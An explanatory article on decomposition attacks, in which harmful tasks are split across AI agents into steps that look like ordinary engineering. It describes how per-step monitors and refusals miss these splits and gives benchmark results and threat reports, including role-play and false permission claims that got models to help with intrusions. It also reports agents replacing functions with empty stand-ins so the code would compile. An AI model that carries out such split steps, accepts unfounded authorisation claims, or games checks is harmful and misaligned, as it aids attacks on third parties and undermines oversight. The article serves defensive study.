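# Workflow indistinguishability: harmful tasks split into steps that look like ordinary engineering

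## How agents share engineering work, and who checks it

Workflow indistinguishability means that whoever monitors a group of AI agents cannot tell the steps of a harmful task from ordinary engineering. It can arise when someone divides the task among several agents, so that one exports a file, another tidies some columns and a third publishes a page. Each step looks like routine software work, and the harm comes from combining them. This matters for AI safety because many of the usual checks on agents examine one request or action at a time, and companies now divide very large amounts of legitimate work among agents in the same way.

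Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as language models using tools in a loop. The tools might include a command line, a code repository or a database. The model reads a request and writes a tool call, a short structured instruction to open a file or run a command. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of a user who asks it to fix failing tests. That single request might lead the agent to run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again, which takes about six tool calls.

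All of this happens within a session, which is one continuous run of an agent with its own context (the text the model can process at once). By default, a new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, though some notes carry over, such as project instructions and the opening part of a memory file.

Software teams organise their work with tickets, which are written requests on a shared board, each with a title, a description and a status such as "to do" or "done". Whoever takes a ticket changes the code in a repository, which is a shared store of the program's source and its history, and then proposes the change to colleagues as a pull request. If they approve, the change joins the main version. An automated pipeline often runs next. GitHub, a company that hosts code repositories, offers one that builds the program from its source, tests it and deploys it,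 which means putting the new version into use. A ticket, a pull request, a message between agents and a single tool call can each be one step of a larger task.

The orchestrator, which divides that larger task and hands out the parts, may be a person, a program or another agent. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, an orchestration program built by OpenAI's engineers. Symphony watches a ticket board, gives each open ticket its own agent and isolated workspace, and restarts agents that crash. For a big job, an agent first writes a plan. Once the engineers are happy with it, the agent breaks it into a tree of tickets and marks which ones must wait for others. Agents also file new tickets when they notice problems outside their own assignments, and other agents pick up many of these. An agent may therefore carry out a ticket that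 another agent wrote, with a person looking only at the result.

### Why teams divide the work

The simplest reason to split work among agents is that a single agent can run out of context. When a long session fills its context, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on can disappear. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends handing side jobs to subagents, helper agents that work in their own context and return only a summary. The main agent then doesn't have to read, for example, the hundreds of log lines that a subagent read. By default, a subagent starts without the main conversation.

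Parallel work also saves time. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each subagent makes several tool calls at once. Anthropic reported that this cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. In the same June 2025 post, Anthropic judged most coding tasks a poor fit for this approach because they had fewer parts that agents could work on in parallel, but that judgement is now outdated.

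Security is another reason to divide work among agents. Under the principle of least privilege, each worker should have only the access its job requires. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for example, can search a codebase but has no tool for writing or editing files, so its mistakes do less damage. Teams can also define their own specialists with separate instructions, tools and permissions. This makes it hard to treat a narrow assignment as a warning sign, because well-run systems produce narrow assignments on purpose.

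Human attention is also limited. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that most engineers could manage three to five agent sessions before switching between them became painful. With Symphony, those engineers reviewed finished work instead of steering agents, and the number of accepted pull requests rose by 500% in three weeks on some OpenAI teams. Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that they could no longer correct an agent in the middle of a job.

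### One engineer and 64 agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the clearest example of the scale that agents' shared engineering work can reach. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used a pre-release Claude model to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

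Sumner ran about 50 workflows over those days, each a scripted loop that handed tasks to agents. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 agents. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. When the first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors (places where the code would not translate into a working program), the workflow sorted them by component and divided them among the 64 agents. In the busiest hour, the agents recorded 695 changes.

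The final change added more than a million lines, far more than one person could read closely in the time available. Sumner read a good deal of the code, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and relied on an automated test suite with over a million checks. When something went wrong, he repaired the loop that had produced the code. At one point he wanted every component to compile, and agents began replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which did compile. Each agent had done what its step literally required, but the program was no closer to working. It took a person watching across many steps to notice this and change the instructions.

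All the tests passed before the merge, but Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line that updated a record ran in every version of the Zig program, but the Rust compiler silently dropped it from the release version.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, so the estimate deserves some caution. The port does seem to be in use. The software blogger Willison (2026) found Bun version 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code when the latest numbered release was 1.3.14. This fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code has shipped the Rust version since June.

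### What each check can see

Work like this is commonly subject to five kinds of check. Each has its own view, meaning the part of the activity it can observe.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can base a refusal only on what is in its context. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave openly harmful tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, and recorded at which stage they refused. Working alone on 160 coding tasks, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused 84.4% at the planning stage and completed 9.4%. When the researchers arranged four copies in a chain as designer, coder, reviewer and tester, planning refusals fell to 8.1% and the team completed 42.5% of the tasks. The researchers suspect that the chain is so similar to a normal engineering workflow that a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification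 by the time it reaches the later agents.

Better safety training helped a great deal. The newer GPT-5.4 completed none of the coding tasks, however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles. But in these tests the system received the whole harmful request, so at least one agent had the chance to recognise it. If a person splits the task before any agent sees it, no agent has that chance, and further testing is needed to know whether GPT-5.4's result still holds.

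A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that labels text or actions as acceptable or unacceptable. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the model's output. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky. Such a classifier is usually a per-step monitor, which evaluates one step or one session without seeing the others. A cross-session monitor evaluates evidence from several sessions or accounts together, and someone has to build the links between them.

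Code reviewers look at the proposed change, usually as a "diff" that shows which lines the author added and removed. Sumner gave his reviewing agents only the diff, so that the writing agent's reasoning could not sway them, and they caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled. This restriction is sensible for finding bugs but less useful against a split task (a task whose steps are carried out by separate handlers, so that none of them needs to see the whole). A diff that adds a data export shows how the export works, but it may not show how the file will be used in another ticket.

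Access control checks whether an account's identity and permissions allow it to perform a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading the staff database. It does not ordinarily check what the data is for, or what the same person obtained an hour earlier through a different agent.

Of the five, logs cover the most activity. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file. The Symphony specification requires at least structured logs but leaves the rules on approval and isolation to whoever installs it. But logging alone doesn't block any action. Claude Code also keeps its log files on the user's machine, so a security team that wants to compare ten sessions must first collect them. Timing matters too, because Claude Code can restore a file that an agent edited but can't undo a change to a remote database or the publication of a page.

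### True and false positives

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks performs: the true positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags.

Suppose a company handles 10,010 tickets in a month, and ten of them belong to harmful tasks. Its monitor flags nine of the ten, a true positive rate of 90%. It also flags 100 of the 10,000 innocent tickets, a false positive rate of 1%. Even with those rates, only nine of the 109 flagged tickets, about one in twelve, belong to harmful tasks. At ten minutes each, the security team needs roughly 18 hours to review them all.

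A monitor's true and false positive rates mean little separately. A monitor that flags every ticket has a perfect true positive rate, and one that flags a random tenth of all tickets scores 10% on both measures without distinguishing harmful tickets from innocent ones. The rates also depend on whether a case is a single ticket or a whole project. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent tickets and its errors are independent, an innocent project of three tickets has about a 3% chance of drawing at least one flag, while one of 50 tickets has a chance close to 40%.

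### The staff survey and its twin

A small invented case will serve for the comparisons to come. A company asks its staff about their working conditions and promises that the answers will stay anonymous. The survey software exports answers without names. Some time later three tickets appear on the company's board, and three agents pick them up in separate sessions:

1. Export the staff-survey answers, with each respondent's department, site and start year.
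2. Export the staff list, with name, department, site and start year.
3. Join the two tables on the columns they share, and publish the result on the internal website.

The company is small enough that most combinations of department, site and start year belong to one person. If only one member of the accounts team in Leeds started in 2019, the join puts that person's name beside their answers, and anyone in the company can read what they wrote about their manager. The first agent handled no names, the second handled no answers, and the third had both tables, but neither table records what the company promised.

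A harmless version of this case uses the same three tickets, word for word. The company asked for ideas about improving the offices, and every respondent agreed that colleagues would see the answers with names attached. The software again left the names out of its export, so somebody filed tickets to put them back. The agents make the same tool calls and publish a table with the same columns. The two cases differ in what the respondents agreed to, which appears in the survey invitation but not in the tickets. A monitor that reads only the tickets and blocks the first set will also block the second.

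## What it means to split a harmful task

The two sets of survey tickets match word for word, yet only one of them does harm. A definition of a harmful split task therefore has to look past the wording of the steps to the whole they add up to. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, offer one with four criteria. They wrote it for DecompBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that measures how agents behave when somebody cuts a harmful task into pieces:

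1. The whole task is harmful.
2. It needs several steps that depend on one another, so no single action completes it.
3. Each step is benign on its own, and carrying out all of them achieves the harmful whole.
4. The whole is too difficult for a weak model that has no safety training.

### The criteria applied to the staff survey

The survey task as a whole is harmful only because respondents were promised anonymity, and the tickets don't mention that promise. DecompBench avoids this problem because its tasks, before they are split, state a harmful goal. Its category for targeting individuals includes identifying whistleblowers, which is similar to the survey task. An agent asked outright to unmask the critics in an anonymous survey would know from the request that they had been promised anonymity.

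The survey also has dependent steps. The join needs the output of both exports, but neither export depends on the other. Kothamasu and colleagues draw such tasks as graphs, with an arrow from each step to any step that uses its output. The same harm can take a different number of steps in different systems. If the company kept both tables in one database, a single query could export and join them, and only the publishing would remain.

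Judging whether each step is benign is harder. The two exports clearly are, since companies routinely export survey results and staff lists. The join is more doubtful, because the agent doing it can see that it is attaching names to opinions about managers. An experienced personnel officer would probably ask whether the respondents had agreed before going ahead. But the same ticket is proper in the twin case, so the instruction isn't harmful in itself. Whether a step counts as benign depends partly on what else the person judging it knows.

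Other researchers define the split slightly differently. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) requires that the requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ together accomplish the harmful aim *h* and that no single request does. Read literally, this would admit an openly suspicious request that doesn't accomplish *h* on its own. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring that a filter should allow each request when it sees that request alone, from an account with no history. The stricter condition is the relevant one for workflow indistinguishability, because a per-step monitor could catch an openly suspicious step.

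The survey fails the difficulty criterion because anyone with a spreadsheet can join two tables, and so could a small unrestricted model. Kothamasu and colleagues included this criterion because an attacker who can give the whole job to a weak, compliant model has no reason to split it. The survey agents contribute access to the staff records but very little skill. A company monitoring its own agents can set the criterion aside, since an easy breach of confidence hurts people as much as a difficult one. The criterion matters more to someone who wants to know how much a capable model adds to what an attacker could already do.

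### Where the idea came from

The idea of splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps is older than language models. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) credit the novelist Isaac Asimov with a version in which several robots each do something that looks innocent to them, but their combined actions poison a person. Asimov meant it as a loophole in his laws of robotics.

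Glukhov and colleagues applied the idea to language models under the name "mosaic prompts". The user asks for permissible parts in separate sessions and then assembles them into a forbidden text *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*'s are the parts and *S* is the structure that joins them. A filter checks one *e* at a time and has no access to *S*. The danger is limited because the user has to know *S* or learn it somewhere. For example, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't help a person who must already know the text to arrange them. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a better text filter to solve it.

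*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested splitting tasks across different models. A strong model did the hard but benign parts, and a weaker, less restricted model did the easy but malicious parts. On 300 tasks that called for a program with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed much more than 3% alone. Those models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 graded the results. The design also departs from DecompBench's definition because the weak model's share of the work was openly malicious, though the strong model's provider would have received only the benign share.

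*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "decomposition attack", which later papers have kept. It measured how far a model's permitted answers moved the questioner towards forbidden knowledge, whereas earlier tests had counted a success when a model produced a forbidden answer. If the questioner's confidence in the correct answer rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the leak is *p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀). With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the questioner still gives the correct answer less than a 1% chance. In the paper's tests, splitting a question leaked more on average than a conventional attempt to force the answer out.

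Research has since moved from questions and answers to agents that act through tools. Pramod and colleagues assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts to study whether and when each one turns harmful. Sun and colleagues study attackers who spread their requests over accounts that the service can't connect, which makes things harder for defences that rely on a record of earlier requests.

### Who knows the aim

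Splits differ in what separates the steps, and this largely decides who is in a position to notice the harm.

| Split across | What each handler sees | Who knows the aim | Who could see every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in one session | The conversation so far | The user | The agent itself |
| Sessions on one account | One session, plus any files or notes left behind | The user | The provider, from its logs |
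| Agents in one system | The part the agent receives | The user, and the orchestrator if it gets the whole request | Whoever runs the system |
| Accounts with one provider | One account's requests | The person behind the accounts | The provider, but without knowing which accounts belong together |
| Model providers | The requests sent to one provider | The person who combines the results | Only that person |

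These kinds can overlap. For example, one person might run several agents under several accounts and send one sensitive part of the task to a model on their own computer, where no provider keeps a log.

Accounts also don't reliably show who is behind a set of requests, so Sun and colleagues distinguish two groupings. A "linkable group" is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance through a shared account. An "access coalition" is a set of requests whose answers end up with the same party. The harm depends on the access coalition, but the service's records show linkable groups. Ten employees on one company account form one linkable group, though they may never discuss their work with each other. One attacker with ten accounts forms a single coalition spread over ten linkable groups.

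In the survey example, the task is split across agents and sessions inside one company. All three tickets are on the same board, so the company could see every step if it looked. It is less clear who, if anyone, knows the aim. One person may have filed all three tickets to expose a colleague, or three people may have filed one each without any of them intending the result.

### Neighbouring problems

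A split harmful task has the same form as ordinary delegation, such as agents passing tickets to each other in Symphony, and differs only in that the task as a whole is harmful.

In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction arrives in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is usually the victim, whereas in a split task the user gives the instructions. Pramod and colleagues mark a "harm window" in each transcript, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the action that completes the harm. Its median length was ten messages for split tasks and two for injections. A language model wrote the agents' replies in these transcripts, so the exact lengths may not carry over to real use. The gap makes sense, though, because an injection usually carries its whole demand in one message, while a split task spreads it over several.

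Gradual persuasion is more similar to task splitting. The user leads a model through a long conversation until it gives an answer it would have refused at the start. A monitor that reads this answer can recognise it as forbidden, whereas Sun and colleagues point out that no single answer in a split task need be forbidden. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested a form of gradual persuasion on coding assistants. Their multi-turn engineering workflow produced 816 unsafe responses out of 816, compared with 8 out of 816 in each of their direct tests, according to Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code*.

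Finally, a plan can violate a rule without anyone intending it. Suppose the personnel department exports the survey, the office manager exports the staff list for a seating plan, and a helpful analyst asks an agent to combine everything for the internal website. This harms the respondents as much as a deliberate attack would, but the remedy may be much simpler. A reminder of the promise would probably stop the analyst, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to expose a colleague.

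### What DecompBench found

DecompBench contains 253 harmful tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues began with 101 handwritten outlines, each with a harmful goal and a graph of the steps towards it. They also catalogued 335 neutral actions available in the test environment, such as querying a database or posting a message. Software fitted suitable actions to the outlines, one language model rejected implausible combinations, and another described each surviving task in plain language. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

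The tasks fall into eight categories: data theft, destruction of systems or data, tampering with audit records, targeting of individuals, unauthorised access, financial crime, social engineering (deceiving people into giving help or information), and attacks through code that other software relies on. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the tasks. The agents work with real software, including a database, a code repository and a file store, and each task involves an average of 2.6 such services.

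A language model divided the tasks into 1,522 steps, with three to nine per task and a mean of six. Splitting a task doesn't by itself make the steps benign. An instruction to add rows to a table is neutral, but a safety filter readily refuses one that names the audit log and specifies a false date. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore checked whether their steps looked harmless by showing each one, without the other steps or the whole task, to three guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the steps benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. One person labelled a random sample of 150 steps and agreed with each guard on at least 94% of them.

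Those figures amount to a true positive rate of about 3% per step. If each step were flagged independently, about 17% of six-step tasks would have at least one flagged step. DecompBench does not include harmless versions of its tasks, so it gives no false positive rate for comparison.

Seven agents then attempted every task in two forms. In the first, the agent received the whole request at once. In the second, it received the steps in order, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each one, so only changes to the files and databases carried over. This imitates an attacker who opens a new account for every step. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check on the result, such as whether a certain row was now in the database. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any step.

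| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

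Refusals fall sharply for every agent, including the two newest, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Those two refused more split tasks than the others and completed fewer than the smaller models from the same companies, but better safety training doesn't explain all of this. Claude Opus 5 completed about 25 percentage points fewer split tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5, and refusals account for only about eight of those points. The rest were tasks that Opus 5 attempted and got wrong, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking after reading its runs. Across the seven agents, between 68% and 97% of failures on split tasks were mistakes rather than refusals. Such mistakes are an unreliable defense because they tend to become rarer as models improve.

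An agent may cause harm even if it fails to complete the task. In 57% of 198 failed GPT-5-mini runs, the first error came in the last third of the steps. By then, the agent may already have copied a customer table or changed somebody's permissions.

To test the difficulty criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model altered to stop it refusing requests. It refused none of them and completed none. This supports the criterion, but the result for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is also small and openly available, weakens it somewhat. That model completed 15.7% of the whole tasks, so an attacker could have used it for those without splitting them.

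DecompBench's tasks are unusually easy to split because the researchers built them for that purpose. When they ran three of the agents on 365 tasks from another benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, splitting had a smaller effect. GPT-5-mini's refusals fell from 46.0% to 24.4%, and its completions rose from 32.6% to 48.5%. DecompBench therefore shows what happens when a harmful task divides cleanly, but provides little evidence about how many harmful tasks do. The four largest models also had only one run each, and the tests did not include the account monitoring a provider might use in practice.

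### When the system does the splitting

A user can also submit the whole request and let an orchestrator split it. The comparison by Hagag and colleagues of one agent with a chain of four on coding tasks was part of a larger study of 13 architectures, which covered 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 in coding and 44 on a desktop computer. The researchers varied the agents' roles, their lines of communication and their access to shared memory. The figures below are for GPT-4o unless another model is named.

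Roles had the largest effect in the browser. A single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. When an orchestrator planned the work and one other agent carried it out, the figure fell to 5%, perhaps because the orchestrator still considered the request as a whole. When the work was split among specialists that each had only some of the browser controls, the figure was 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this split leaves a gap in responsibility, because the orchestrator divides the task without judging it and the specialists receive instructions too narrow to judge.

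In coding, by contrast, teams with more specialists completed fewer of the harmful tasks. Teams with two, three and four specialists completed 25.6%, 23.8% and 17.5%, all higher than the single agent's 9.4%. With three specialists, 38.8% of the tasks ended after the planning stage with an agent refusing its part. So an agent can sometimes recognise harm in a fragment, at least when the fragment is code and the system hasn't tried to make it look innocent.

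Hagag and colleagues tried three ways of connecting four specialists. In a star, all messages pass through the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents talk to one another directly and can all see the goal. The share of harmful tasks completed was:

| | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
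| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star layout was the worst arrangement in the browser but the best of the three team layouts in the other two settings. The mesh layout's browser result fits the idea that agents refuse more often when they can see the whole aim, but in coding the mesh did worse than a single agent. The desktop tests used so few tasks that the difference between 4.5% and 9.1% is two tasks.

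Sharing memory, which lets each agent see what the others have done, helped very little. The researchers compared private with fully shared memory in the star and the mesh in all three settings, making six comparisons. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) count one improvement, one case with no change and four that became modestly worse. The paper itself lists two as worse and three as showing no effect. Both counts are defensible because most of the changes are tiny. In the browser, for example, the star went from 31% to 33%, a difference of two tasks in a hundred. The one improvement was in the coding mesh, where completions fell from 20.6% to 15.0%.

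The choice of model often mattered more than how the agents were arranged. In the browser, GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 never more than 7%, but with two specialists, Qwen3-VL rose from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. A company couldn't have noticed the problem from its ordinary performance figures, because GPT-4o's specialist teams were slightly better than the single agent at legitimate browser work. The study included no monitors, so it doesn't show how much of this a separate check would have caught.

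GPT-5.4 had an advantage because each harmful request entered the system whole. In DecompBench's split runs, the agent never received the full request, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed 48.2% of the split tasks. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the benefit of refusal training depends on the model seeing what it is supposed to refuse.

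### The case for letting benign steps through

There is a good case that an agent does nothing wrong by carrying out a benign step, and shouldn't refuse it, because ordinary users need the same steps. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 innocent requests for the pieces of functionality that make up their 91 harmful tasks, and a service that blocks such a request may be turning away an honest customer. Jones and colleagues add that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm without ever producing a malicious output. Their example is a model that is good at explaining server logs, which might help an attacker but might also help a developer fix a bug, and the benefit may outweigh the risk.

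Refusing more often is also an inefficient way to stop split tasks, because it blocks many harmless requests. Suppose a monitor can't tell harmful steps from innocent ones and blocks one request in a hundred at random. It would interrupt about 6% of six-step harmful tasks, assuming the attacker doesn't try again. To interrupt half of them, it would have to block about 11% of all requests, from honest users as well as attackers. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that, for questions and answers, any defence that guarantees a limit on leaked information also makes the model less useful to honest users.

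This is a strong argument against refusing benign steps but a much weaker one for ignoring them, because a defender has other options. The access controls that Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023 limit which data and tools a request can reach, however innocent its wording. In the survey case, the company could let both exports run and ask, before anything goes on the website, whether the respondents had agreed to be named. That question would delay the harmless project by a few minutes and stop the harmful one. The three agents may well be blameless, like Asimov's robots, but the company made the promise to its staff and can see all three tickets on its own board.

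The objection is hardest to answer when an attacker splits the task among several model providers. Each provider receives a request that it would be right to grant to almost anyone, and none of them sees the other pieces or what the attacker builds with them.

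## What threat reports and recovered logs show

Benchmarks like DecompBench show that splitting a harmful task works when researchers do it carefully. Evidence on whether real attackers do the same comes from reports that AI companies publish after banning accounts, and from session logs that investigators recover from attackers' machines. Both show attackers dividing work among agents and sessions. They also show many attackers using a simpler method, getting the model to comply by telling it they had permission.

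### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on the company's own view of how the group used Claude. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

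The group's software used Claude as an orchestrator. It split each operation into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing passwords and extracting data, and gave them to Claude subagents. Anthropic says that each job looked legitimate on its own and that Claude did them without access to the wider malicious context. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations. In one sequence in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

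That looks like a clear case of task splitting, and Anthropic also gives a second explanation. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. "The key was role-play", Anthropic writes. The explanations could both be right if splitting and role-play mattered for different agents. A subagent that checks whether a password works sees very little of the campaign, but an orchestrator that hands out several stages of a break-in needs some reason to treat the break-in as legitimate. This reading is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects, so the report doesn't show how far the group would have got with only one of them.

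The false story probably helped with the subagents too. Some of the steps in the report, such as extracting scrambled passwords from a database or creating a hidden user account, would look odd in ordinary engineering work but normal in a penetration test, where a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. GTG-1002 is therefore a weaker example of workflow indistinguishability than the staff survey, whose exports would look normal in almost any office.

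The report's only explanation of how Anthropic noticed the attack is that its sustained nature eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Investigators therefore seem to have connected most of the accounts after the first alarm, and the alarm seems to have come more from the volume of requests than from anyone recognising a plan in the separate pieces. A group sending a few requests a day would have produced a much weaker signal. Anthropic has since said that it is developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations, which is also the purpose of the cross-session monitors discussed later.

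Outsiders can check very little of this. The account of how the work was split may well be accurate, but it rests on Anthropic's word. The report names no victims and includes no prompts, no count of accounts or sessions, and no technical traces, such as network addresses, that another security team could look for in its own records. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't show the calculation. The company has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears, though it also reports that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

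### What Cisco Talos found on attackers' machines

*Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, is based on prompt logs and related files from machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Such logs can show activity that a provider can't see, because one machine may hold records of work with several companies' models. Talos doesn't say how many logs it read or how often each method succeeded.

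Talos reports that the model usually complied when the user simply stated that they were allowed to do the work. Claims to own the target were among the most common of these statements. Other operators described their targets as practice exercises, or saved a general permission in the files that an agent reads at the start of each session. Talos also found operators who spread risky work over several sessions and files, and judged this effective. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* gives that finding more prominence than Talos's own account does.

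The operations that Talos describes at length differ in how much of the work a single agent could see:

| Operation | Material recovered | What the model could see | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk email to tens of millions of addresses | Five sessions | The operator's aims and the sources of the addresses | Called it close to phishing, then accepted an unsupported claim that the recipients were the operator's own users |
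| Access to private camera streams and paid AI services | Two sessions with more than 4,200 tool actions | Nearly the whole project | Carried on; Talos describes no refusal |
| Attacks on Brazilian shops, health sites and other services | 64 sessions with more than 500 shell commands | One site or one technique at a time | Refused some requests and accepted short claims of ownership for others |
| A tool for flooding servers with traffic | One long conversation | More and more as the work went on | Objected after it had built the basic tool |

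The camera case is very hard to explain by task splitting. Across two sessions and thousands of actions, the agent handled other people's live services while the operator kept calling the work a capture-the-flag contest, a security game played on targets set up for the purpose. The agent continued despite plenty of evidence that this was false.

The traffic-flooding case is closer to a split task, though all of it took place in one conversation. The operator began by asking for a way to test the protection on a home network. Later messages showed the real purpose, along with signs that the operator already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By then the model's objections could only slow repairs and improvements. A refusal that comes too late has the same practical result as a missed detection, so it matters how early in a task a monitor can act.

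Some of the operators used several agents for reasons unrelated to evasion. One, who collected passwords and access keys from vulnerable websites, kept an instruction file that required the assistant to start three to five research agents before writing code for each new service. The stated purpose was thoroughness, and Anthropic's research system starts the same number of subagents. Talos recovered no conversations from this operator, so it can't tell whether any model objected.

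Refusals sometimes held. Several models asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one explained which tests it would and would not run. But when a model refused to help an operator attack small applications inside the messaging service Telegram, the operator switched to a model without such safeguards, which did the work. The refusal would still count as a success in the first provider's refusal rate, although at least one of the attacks copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

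### Hephaestus

The clearest example of deliberate splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that runs an attack without human direction, from the first survey of a target to lasting control of it. Talos counted more than a dozen agent roles and 15 numbered playbooks, each covering one stage. No agent had the full objective, and Talos calls this division the toolkit's core evasion technique. The operators ran several campaigns over a few months and broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign in the recovered files that a model had refused anything.

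Oasis Security, a South Korean company, had obtained the toolkit earlier and announced its analysis on 28 May 2026. According to *AI 해커, 탈취 계정 텔레그램서 판매"…'AI 공격' 현실로* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Money Today (머니투데이), Oasis found a Claude-based system with six agent roles and evidence of attacks on government bodies and schools in Indonesia and Bangladesh and on South Korean universities. The attacker sold stolen accounts through a Telegram channel with about 4,500 subscribers. Oasis reported far fewer roles than Talos, but the two companies may have examined different versions or counted differently.

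According to the article, Oasis also found that a single file, CLAUDE.md, controlled the whole flow of the attack, while a second file defined the roles. Claude Code normally reads a file with that name at the start of a session as the project's instructions. If it did so here, at least one agent could see how the stages fitted together, which would complicate the claim that no agent held the full objective.

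The roles weren't especially innocent either. One agent exploited weaknesses, another secured continued access after the break-in, and another collected account details. As with GTG-1002, these steps resemble penetration testing far more than routine software work. Talos says the operators also worded their instructions neutrally, so the lack of refusals could come from the splitting, the wording, or a model that would do this kind of security work for anyone. It would help to give one agent the whole job in the same neutral wording and count how often it refused. Neither Talos nor the newspaper's account of the Oasis analysis reports such a test.

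### A thousand sessions from one attacker

The best evidence that splitting a harmful task into steps is often unnecessary comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a June 2026 report by OALABS Research, a group of malware analysts. The logs come from a server that an attacker had taken over and was using to attack others. Its owner, a friend of the group, discovered this and copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. Because the attacker had run the agents on that server, the folder held more than 1,000 complete sessions, including the prompts, the tool calls and the models' reasoning. They document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

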